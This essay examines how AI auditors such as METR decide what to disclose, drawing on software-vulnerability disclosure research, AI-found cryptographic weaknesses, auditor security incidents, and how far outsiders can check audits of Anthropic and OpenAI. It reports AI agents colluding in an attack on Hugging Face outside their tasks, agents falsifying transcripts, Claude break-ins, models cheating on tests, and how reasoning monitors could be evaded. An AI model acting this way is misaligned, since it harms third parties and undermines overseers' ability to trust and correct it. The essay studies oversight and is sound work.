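How much publication helps attackers depends partly on how much it adds to what they would have known anyway. They may discover a weakness independently or learn it from each other, in which case secrecy protects nobody. They also need the skill and equipment to use what they read.

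Defenders, like attackers, have to understand the finding and use it. The benefit to defenders also depends on whether a good fix exists, or would probably be found if more people worked on the problem, and on how easily the fix can reach everyone who needs it. Publication favours defence when attackers already know much of the finding and defenders can respond quickly and widely.

Suppose an auditor finds that a widely used server program sometimes skips its password check. Skilled hackers may already know about the flaw, and many more could exploit it if they read about it. But the program's maker can probably write a fix within weeks and send it out as an automatic update. The sensible course is to tell the maker privately and publish once the fix is ready. Publishing then still carries some risk, because some customers will be slow to install the fix and attackers can study it to work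 out what was wrong.

An audit might find that a model can explain how to get past a step that usually defeats amateurs trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Few attackers would already know the method. The finding matters because it reduces the skill they need, though many would still lack the laboratory skills to use it. A vaccine could take months or years to develop and would then have to reach a large part of the world's population. Publishing the method would therefore help attackers much more than defenders, even after a delay of a few months.

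Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but that nobody should assume the same of AI research. They thought AI researchers had borrowed too readily from computer security and should also learn from other fields. Their argument is theoretical, so it can help an auditor ask the right questions but not decide how much weight each answer deserves.

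Many audit findings both expose a weakness and contain dangerous knowledge. Suppose a model gives an auditor dangerous biological instructions. The model's failure to refuse resembles a software flaw, because the company can fix it for every user at once by adding a filter on its own servers. No such fix exists for the instructions themselves. The auditor can therefore give the company the full transcript, wait for the repair, and then publish that the model had answered a class of biological questions, without ever publishing the answer.

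A repair is much less effective for open-weight models, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded. It may also be incomplete when the same trick works on several companies' products. An auditor that tells only its client and publishes after the client's repair could put the other companies' customers at risk.

### What happened when people disclosed software flaws

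Researchers have measured both effects in software security. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, and SecurityFocus, a website that published them. It found that public disclosure of a flaw made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. Makers also responded faster to more severe flaws.

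The effect on attacks is harder to measure, because defenders may not notice attacks that use a secret flaw. Bilge and Dumitraș addressed this in *Before We Knew It* (2012) by searching past records of files downloaded by 11 million computers for malicious files that appeared before the flaws they exploited were disclosed. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously known were used that early. These attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw was disclosed. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

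Secrecy therefore failed to protect the victims of those 18 flaws for most of a year, but publication brought in far more attackers. The study covered only flaws that attackers had used, so it does not show how often attackers know about a secret flaw. An attack after disclosure is less likely to succeed if the target has installed a patch, so 100,000 times as many attacks does not mean 100,000 times as much damage.

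*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2011) compared methods of disclosing security flaws, using alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. When a flaw was disclosed immediately, attacks began sooner and reached slightly more clients, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower, possibly because early publicity also led defenders to act sooner.

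None of these studies was a controlled experiment, and people who disclosed flaws immediately may have disclosed different kinds of flaws from those who waited. Together, though, the studies suggest that disclosure speeds up both attackers and defenders, so the outcome depends on how much time each needs.

Suppose a company would take 10 weeks on average to repair a flaw in secret, and disclosure makes a repair 2.5 times as likely in any given week. The average repair time then falls to 4 weeks. If an auditor publishes the flaw immediately, attackers have about 4 weeks to use it. Keeping it secret is worse only if attackers would still know about it for more than 4 of the 10 weeks, or 40% of the time. This threshold is 1/2.5 and does not depend on the original repair time.

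The real threshold is probably higher, because many more attackers use a published flaw than a secret one. But customers who know about a flaw can sometimes switch off the affected product, which lowers the threshold. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, compromises between secrecy and immediate publication by normally giving makers 90 days before it publishes. The deadline gives makers a reason to hurry without telling attackers what to look for. An audit contract could set a similar deadline, with extensions for weaknesses that have no known fix.

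These figures come from a time when people wrote attacks by hand. AI can now help an attacker turn a short description into a working attack, and help a defender find and repair the underlying flaw. The old measurements can't show which effect is larger, so an auditor shouldn't treat 90 days, or a 40% threshold, as a standard for AI models.

### The lattice papers and the secret discoveries

AI companies faced a harder version of this choice in late 2026, when unreleased models they were testing found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and software updates. An outside auditor with similar access could find the same weaknesses and would have to decide what to publish.

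Anthropic had already handled one such finding the way software researchers usually do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The attack affected no system in use. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and agreed with them on when to announce it in July. The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack became public, but by then they had had weeks to check the mathematics.

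On 16 November, Anthropic shared four draft papers with independent cryptographers and the US government. The papers concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions and the basis of several methods meant to withstand quantum computers. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, rumours then spread that an AI company had broken widely used encryption. Anthropic published the papers on 30 November so that outsiders could check them.

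The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, published its own assessment the same day. The main result was a quantum algorithm for attacking the kind of lattice used in two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For a fixed number of lattice components, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each component. Cryptographers had expected much faster growth, which would have made large lattices safer.

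Both standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the improvement doesn't make them easier to break today. CIRG estimated in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break their smallest versions. Older attacks need much less computation but are still far beyond practical reach. A day after publication, the security firm Trail of Bits reached the same conclusion in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026).

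Publication was a good choice by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria because it gave attackers almost nothing they could use and alerted designers to a possible weakness years before it might matter. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, and criminals can also read the papers. But CIRG also gave defenders advice they could follow at once, such as choosing the highest security level each application can support and combining methods that rely on different mathematics.

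CIRG also asked AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had put into each. Auditors of AI models could usefully disclose the same information. A report that 200 hours of attacks failed to defeat a filter helps readers judge the filter without giving attackers a working method, although it may help attackers avoid repeating some failures.

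On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but did not name the affected algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that it was unclear at first whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers.

The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the papers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit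 it.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found the cryptographic weaknesses, which were in the underlying mathematics. They said they had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies won't publish their methods.

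The argument for withholding the methods is strong because they affect systems in use and the remedy will take a long time to spread. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain's timetable allows until the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and a June order by President Trump gives US agencies until 2035 to finish.

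The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt when they can. Switching to better encryption won't protect messages they have already copied, so publishing methods for breaking the old encryption could expose those messages even after every system has switched.

But the secrecy may not last. If, as the companies say, two of them found the weaknesses independently within months, a third could too, including one outside the United States. Both had exceptionally capable unreleased models, which limits who could repeat the work now, but other developers will catch up. Defenders should therefore use the extra time secrecy gives them to replace old systems.

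### What the warning gave away

The official advice also offered clues to the secret. Alongside the warning, the NSA told operators of classified systems to find and remove several encryption methods that are not approved for those systems, some of which are common elsewhere. The agency did not claim that anyone had broken them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list that the secret might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken, though he noted that cryptographers use "broken" in a technical sense.

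Neither account confirms what the companies found, but both show how hard it is to warn people about a weakness without helping attackers guess it. An attacker who knows that a weakness exists, and roughly where it is, has an easier task than the person who first found it.

The partial warning also confused defenders. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. On the same day, Whitehouse confirmed a valid discovery. The two statements may be compatible, since a valid weakness doesn't always allow a practical attack, but a bank deciding what to replace first couldn't tell whether they were. *The world is not ending*, an Axios article by Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), attributed market turmoil to a week of conflicting warnings.

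Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, worries that panic will lead organisations to replace their encryption in a hurry and bring down important systems. He wants independent cryptographers to receive briefings they can discuss freely, and he wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak publicly for the government. NIST (2026) had expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards on 3 December and urged a faster transition, but named no affected algorithms. Soghoian says the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

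He also recounts a Reuters report that the NSA had halted the AI companies' cryptography research and proposed rules for future work, including a "first look" at findings. Seeing findings early would help the agency warn defenders, but it would also worsen the conflict between its defensive work and its spying.

The published papers caused less lasting confusion than the secret discoveries, but openness may not be the reason. The papers described an attack that nobody could use, so experts who had seen the full evidence could reassure the public. Publishing a practical attack might have caused panic and thefts. Even the harmless papers led to days of rumours before publication and a backlash from security specialists afterwards.

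The comparison supports treating the method separately from the list of affected systems. Attackers need the method, while defenders mainly need to know what to replace and how soon. Naming the algorithms would still help rival researchers focus their work, but the NSA's list and the leaks have already made that secret less valuable. The government and companies could let a panel like CIRG examine the evidence in private, then publish its view of the severity and the order in which to replace systems. The public would have to rely on the panel, but its members would have no part in the discovery or in espionage.

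### Two versions of a security report

Businesses that buy cloud services can already learn about a supplier's security without its weaknesses being made public. American accountants developed two kinds of report for this purpose, SOC 2 and SOC 3. In both, an independent accountant compares the supplier's controls, such as its rules for granting access to servers, with published criteria. The criteria always cover security, and the supplier can add other areas, such as privacy or the availability of its service.

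A SOC 2 report is restricted to certain readers, typically customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. It describes the supplier's systems and controls in detail. In a Type I report, an accountant assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year, and lists the accountant's tests and results. A customer might learn, for example, that the supplier had failed to close the accounts of 3 out of 40 departing employees on time.

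Anyone may read a SOC 3 report. It uses the same criteria as a SOC 2 report and contains the accountant's opinion, but leaves out the detailed tests and results. The public learns that the controls met the criteria. A customer with the SOC 2 report can also see the exceptions and decide whether they matter.

AI companies could use the same division for reports on how they protect model weights. The criteria would need to be stricter, because a supplier can satisfy SOC 2 with controls it designed itself, which may not stop a hostile state. The public version should also disclose more than a SOC 3 report does, since the people who bear the risk of stolen weights can't all sign a confidentiality agreement. It could give the type of attacker the controls are meant to resist, the number of serious weaknesses the auditor found, and how many the company has fixed.

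Auditors need to make a similar distinction for data centres. Much about these sites is already visible from outside. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the capacity of large AI data centres from satellite photographs and planning permits, so an auditor that confirms a centre's location and approximate power supply tells attackers little. A figure for a company's total computing power helps outsiders judge whether it could have run an undeclared training project. Competitors may want the figure too, but it would be less useful to them if it were several months old.

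Network maps, guards' schedules and the exact software that controls cooling could help someone break into a data centre or shut it down, and most readers of an audit could do nothing useful with them. The company and its suppliers should get these details immediately. The auditor could later publish what kind of weakness it found and how long the repair took, unless other data centres have the same equipment and haven't repaired it yet. Facts that are harmless individually can also be dangerous together, so someone should review the report as a whole as well as line by line.

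### The auditor as a target

Restricting access to a report protects nobody if attackers can steal it from the auditor. METR is an attractive target because companies give it access to unreleased models. It has published unusually detailed accounts of two security incidents in 2026, and it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher meant to require a Google login for the site, but a flaw in its AI-written code silently turned the login off, so anyone on the internet could use the site for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its key to a developer's models, and the agent supplied it.

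Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run about $600,000 worth of queries. METR says it missed the theft partly because its own evaluations also use models heavily and often produce strange error messages. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so nobody was paying a bill that would have revealed the problem, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key. The key worked only on public models, so the attacker gained free computing power but no secrets. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, which also limited what the attacker could reach.

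The second incident, in May, came closer to exposing confidential material. Someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, scanned new services and sent deceptive messages to staff, using AI agents to automate much of the search. While it investigated, METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data.

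At about the same time, a bug in the website where the public can read METR's test transcripts allowed outsiders to query a database of unpublished results. METR had intended the database to hold only results from public models, but someone had mistakenly added sensitive model data. During the investigation, METR took the faulty service offline, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher eventually found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had probed the same service, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the bug.

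METR built the website to publish evidence, then connected it to a database that also held private material, so disclosure and access together created a risk. METR now keeps its public services on separate systems, so a mistake in one of them shouldn't expose internal data. This is a better remedy than publishing less, which would have removed the website.

METR's rules for confidential work also limit how much one mistake can reveal. Only researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and they keep a separate, secret copy of the analysis code for each evaluation. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The rules cover smaller leaks too, such as model names in calendar entries, conversations in rooms with thin walls, and bets on prediction markets where staff may have inside knowledge. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses and praises staff who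 handle information carefully.

METR lets staff reach most services only from approved devices and limits which programs those devices can run. It tests its security at least once a year and gets ongoing advice from outside specialists. It also had a SOC 2 Type I report before the March theft. Such a report covers the design of an organisation's controls on one date, so it couldn't show whether staff would follow them. The researcher's personal server was also outside METR's systems. METR has since tightened its rules on putting credentials on personal equipment, appointed a security lead and begun monitoring keys for unusual use.

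These are one auditor's own accounts, and METR showed the incident report to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response. A less careful auditor might never have noticed similar attacks. Even so, the details suggest that a company should ask, before granting access, which files the auditor will keep, who can open them, how soon it will delete them, and whether it would detect a stolen key. Letting auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises is safer than sending them a copy, but the auditor needs to keep enough notes to defend its conclusions if the company later disputes them.

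## What outsiders could check in the audits of 2025 and 2026

An auditor can use its notes to help defend its conclusions to the company, but most readers will never see those notes and can check an audit only by using what the auditor publishes. METR's audits from October 2025 to November 2026 varied widely in how much readers could check.

| Audit | What METR could see | What the company could hold back | What it held back | Effect on METR's conclusions |
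|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2025:** Anthropic's sabotage report | Full and redacted drafts, internal material, written answers, interviews | Parts of its own report | Passages that METR could read | METR agreed with Anthropic after reading the full text |
| **March 2026:** Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The full text and other non-public evidence | Parts of its own report | Five passages that METR could read | METR promised a new review if later changes to the public text affected its opinion |
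| **May 2026:** Anthropic's section on automated research | The report, and some private evidence from other projects | The data behind its own report | Detailed results of tests, monitoring and a staff survey | METR tried to mark where private evidence informed its view |
| **May 2026:** four companies | Internal models, their chains of thought, and other non-public evidence | Any non-public evidence | Some supporting details | Nothing important beyond the gaps METR noted |
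| **August 2026:** the Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | Any non-public information | Some figures, and all but thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning | Nothing important beyond the gaps METR noted |
| **October 2026:** Anthropic's section on misalignment | One internal report | Anything, including the whole review | Nothing from the review, but some examples from its own public report | The examples lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring |
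| **November 2026:** the speed of Anthropic's research | Extensive internal data, interviews and a private risk report | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | The conclusions relied heavily on it |

### Reviews of Anthropic's own reports

Several of these audits reviewed reports that Anthropic had written about its own models, so readers could compare each review with the report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for possible future duties under its safety framework, and published it with an internal review and one by METR.

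For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions, saw other internal material, and asked staff questions. METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations, and it agreed with Anthropic's assessment. Readers of the public version could follow the argument and knew that an outsider had read the redacted passages, but they couldn't tell whether those passages would have persuaded them.

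Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 changed while METR was reviewing it. METR reviewed both the public version of 11 February and a draft it received on 3 March. When it announced the reviews, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the draft in content, if not word for word. It listed the differences between its two reviews in an appendix, so readers knew which text each judgement applied to. Auditors should always make clear which text they are judging when a company can edit its report after they have read it.

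METR's copy also had five passages that the public version lacked. In the full review, METR (2026) listed its public and non-public evidence separately. The public evidence included the model's "time horizon", which measures the length of tasks it can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. METR had measured several Claude models this way for other purposes, so readers could compare them and notice an odd result. But METR also listed as public evidence some preliminary results from unreleased evaluations, which outsiders could not repeat.

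METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's section on automated research was easier to check because it mainly criticised the reasoning. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

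A reader who knows a survey's result and how many people answered can calculate how uncertain the result is without seeing individual replies. For example, if 20 randomly chosen researchers at a company all say its model could not replace them, up to 14% of the company's researchers could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and anyone with Anthropic's report can assess that objection.

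The full evidence was still private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explained that Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, but gave readers only summaries of them. Readers could therefore judge METR's criticism of the argument, but not whether fuller evidence would have answered it. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

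A summary of redactions can also mislead when an auditor reviews another document, because it covers only the auditor's own text. Anthropic removed nothing from the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it had already left some examples out of the public version of its risk report. Those examples made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader told only that nothing was redacted from the review could easily assume they had seen the same evidence as the reviewers.

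The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight numbered claims in its section on misalignment, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Outsiders can challenge one claim without disputing the whole report. However, Anthropic calls one of the two main models in that section only "Model 2", so outsiders can't identify it and test it themselves.

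Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. Their favourable conclusion is therefore only weak evidence that the risk was low.

### Tests of the models themselves

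An auditor that tests a model directly doesn't have to rely on the company's account of the results, but it may still need the company's help to interpret them. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. Such a review would be misleading if, for example, the developer had trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning.

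According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. The review of the model's reasoning also found many cases of the model cheating on tests. Outsiders could look for cheating in the released product, but they had to trust OpenAI's answers about how it had built the model.

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. Apollo Research also tested the model for deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly working against its developers to pursue unintended goals). In results dated 9 July in its *Scheming research*, Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the versions it was compared with.

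The versions compared included recent OpenAI models and copies saved before release. Outsiders can try similar tests on the public models, but they can't repeat the comparison with the unreleased copies. The conclusion is also only a comparison between models, so it would be equally true if all of them were dangerous.

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR asked what harm AI agents could do inside the four participating companies, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report.

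This arrangement lets a company keep a damaging fact out of the public report, but doesn't let it change METR's judgement of the risk. METR stated that, apart from the gaps it noted, no company had removed anything important to its conclusions. But readers can't compare the public report with the four private ones, and a company that approves fewer disclosures gives its critics less information. The evidence was also more than six weeks old when METR published the report in May, because the assessment covered only the month to 16 March.

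### Six days at OpenAI

In August 2026, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been in contact, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

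OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts during a third visit on 15 and 16 August. METR believes the extra data greatly strengthened the final report.

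The third visit also corrected a mistake. The investigators had thought a label in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a joint project, but it was an agent's name. Someone reading only the published extracts would probably have missed the mistake.

The seven agreed questions included what happened in what order, how the agents worked together, and why they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later.

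The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation, and its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI published a separate report, but the investigators didn't see it beforehand or check its claims. Readers could therefore learn what the agents did in July, but not whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings or whether its fixes would work. A redaction statement can't fill these gaps, because the investigators never examined the evidence.

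Even within the agreed scope, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. This was far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models but accepted no payment. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data, and about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained short passages that the agents had falsified.

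The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets, so readers can tell them from the agents' own words.

A single phrase may show whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule or had misunderstood its task, so the exact wording matters. Outsiders can interpret the 30 quotations themselves, but they have to rely on METR's reading of the rest.

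METR also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and acknowledged that wanting to encourage future investigations had affected some decisions about the text. It said that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those noted in the report. But readers can't detect a change of emphasis without the earlier drafts.

Other researchers have questioned how much such an investigation can establish. Goyal and colleagues noted that the investigators couldn't query the main model. The investigators could therefore study what it had done but not rerun it under different conditions to find out why. Apollo Research traces the problem to a much earlier stage of development, and argued in September that evaluators need the same access as employees to find such problems. METR's report can't show when the problem arose because the agreed scope left out earlier incidents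 during training.

Apollo Research's result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows why access to the company matters as well as access to the model. On 8 July, OpenAI launched the experiments that led to the attack, using Sol among other models. The favourable result is dated 9 July. It does not conflict with what happened in the experiments, because Apollo Research only compared Sol with other models. But someone who read only that result would have learned nothing about the experiments under way inside OpenAI.

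Hugging Face can check METR's account better than most readers can, because it has its own records of the attack. In most audits of internal AI use, no outside party has such records.

### Records the company has missed

A company can also fail to show an auditor something important because it hasn't found it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering records for METR came across further transcripts, which revealed a fourth incident, from January.

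Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Preparing for the audit exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search, so the audit was useful before METR published anything. But finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the wider search was thorough. Even if those four were typical, a search that catches 48% of such incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. Incidents that Anthropic had already found may also be easier to find than the ones it missed.

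An auditor could test the search by adding realistic fake incidents to the transcripts without telling the staff who run it. The company could then publish the share of fake incidents that the search caught, without releasing any transcripts. This would give readers a better idea of how much to trust a report that nothing else happened.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for a slower pace of development and promised outside evaluators more access. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge with a shallow audit, so the pledge's value to the public depends on the terms each company agreed to with its evaluators.

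*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR has six evaluators at Anthropic, and that the company can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Anthropic compared the evaluators' role to that of examiners who work inside banks. The evaluators use company equipment and internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

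EconoTimes also cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability is particularly important for outside readers. If METR finds a weakness in an internal monitoring system, another evaluator needs a record of the test and similar access to confirm it. Having an evaluator inside the company doesn't guarantee either.

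In November, OpenAI announced that its four outside assessors would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. One of them, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of AI models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Apollo Research will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to align or control them or their successors. It will study whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether someone reading the models' reasoning could detect it. This covers much more of a model's development than a test just before release. Apollo Research has the right to explain the limits of its investigation publicly, which should help readers see which of these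 questions it could answer.

Transluce has the narrower task of assessing the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after their main training. Its staff will see selected tests, many old transcripts and some safety documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

A published list of the requests a company refused would help readers judge whether it had shown the evaluator everything that mattered. Suppose Transluce asked for transcripts from ten internal tests and received six. Readers wouldn't learn the results of the other four, but they would know that the six were not the whole record. But the list couldn't reveal evidence that Transluce didn't know to ask for.

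The ban on publishing results about internal-only models will apply to at least one of the models Transluce tests. The ban could hide a serious problem from the public even if Transluce could describe the problem without revealing technical secrets. The OpenAI Foundation's committee can act on the unredacted findings, but outsiders won't be able to check how it responds. METR's terms at Anthropic are better in this respect because they allow narrow redactions instead of excluding an entire group of models.

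In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the OpenAI agreements but says they don't meet chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic by giving embedded evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible. He hopes they are a step towards Altman's stronger pledge.

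Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Even when the evidence is private, readers would learn more from a report that an evaluator tried and failed to disprove a precise claim about a company's monitoring than from a general statement that the monitoring is good. Apollo Research also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

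### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

METR had unusually deep access for its November assessment, which was very heavily redacted. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

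METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa attributes the estimate to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so some may not have agreed.

The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. METR estimated that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

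The estimate depended heavily on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Readers could examine these explanations using public test results, but would struggle to tell from the index alone whether the pace of progress had risen slightly or nearly tripled.

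Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. METR reported that it had found no clear bottleneck, but readers couldn't see which ones it had considered or how it had ruled them out. The bottleneck analysis matters more for predicting future progress than the estimate of past progress does.

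The results for unreleased models make it harder to believe that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz argues that this would have been a reasonable conclusion from the public models alone. Readers can check how METR fitted a trend to the published scores, but they have to trust Anthropic and METR for the scores of models that outsiders can't use.

Readers can also learn from whether the evidence changed an evaluator's mind. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it saw the data. This suggests that the private evidence was informative, although the team could still have misread it. METR could make such changes easier to judge by publishing its staff's estimates before and after they see a company's data.

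Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's assessment as finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The article omitted METR's wide range and its restriction to well-specified tasks, both of which appeared in the full assessment. Even a heavily redacted report therefore lets readers check how accurately others describe its conclusions.

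### Anthropic's public and private wording

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic said publicly in August that it did not believe AI had yet doubled the speed of its research. But Anthropic's private central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low.

Brinsa writes that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement's "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but it would also have been consistent with an estimate of 1.2, so readers could not tell how close Anthropic thought it was to doubling the speed of its research.

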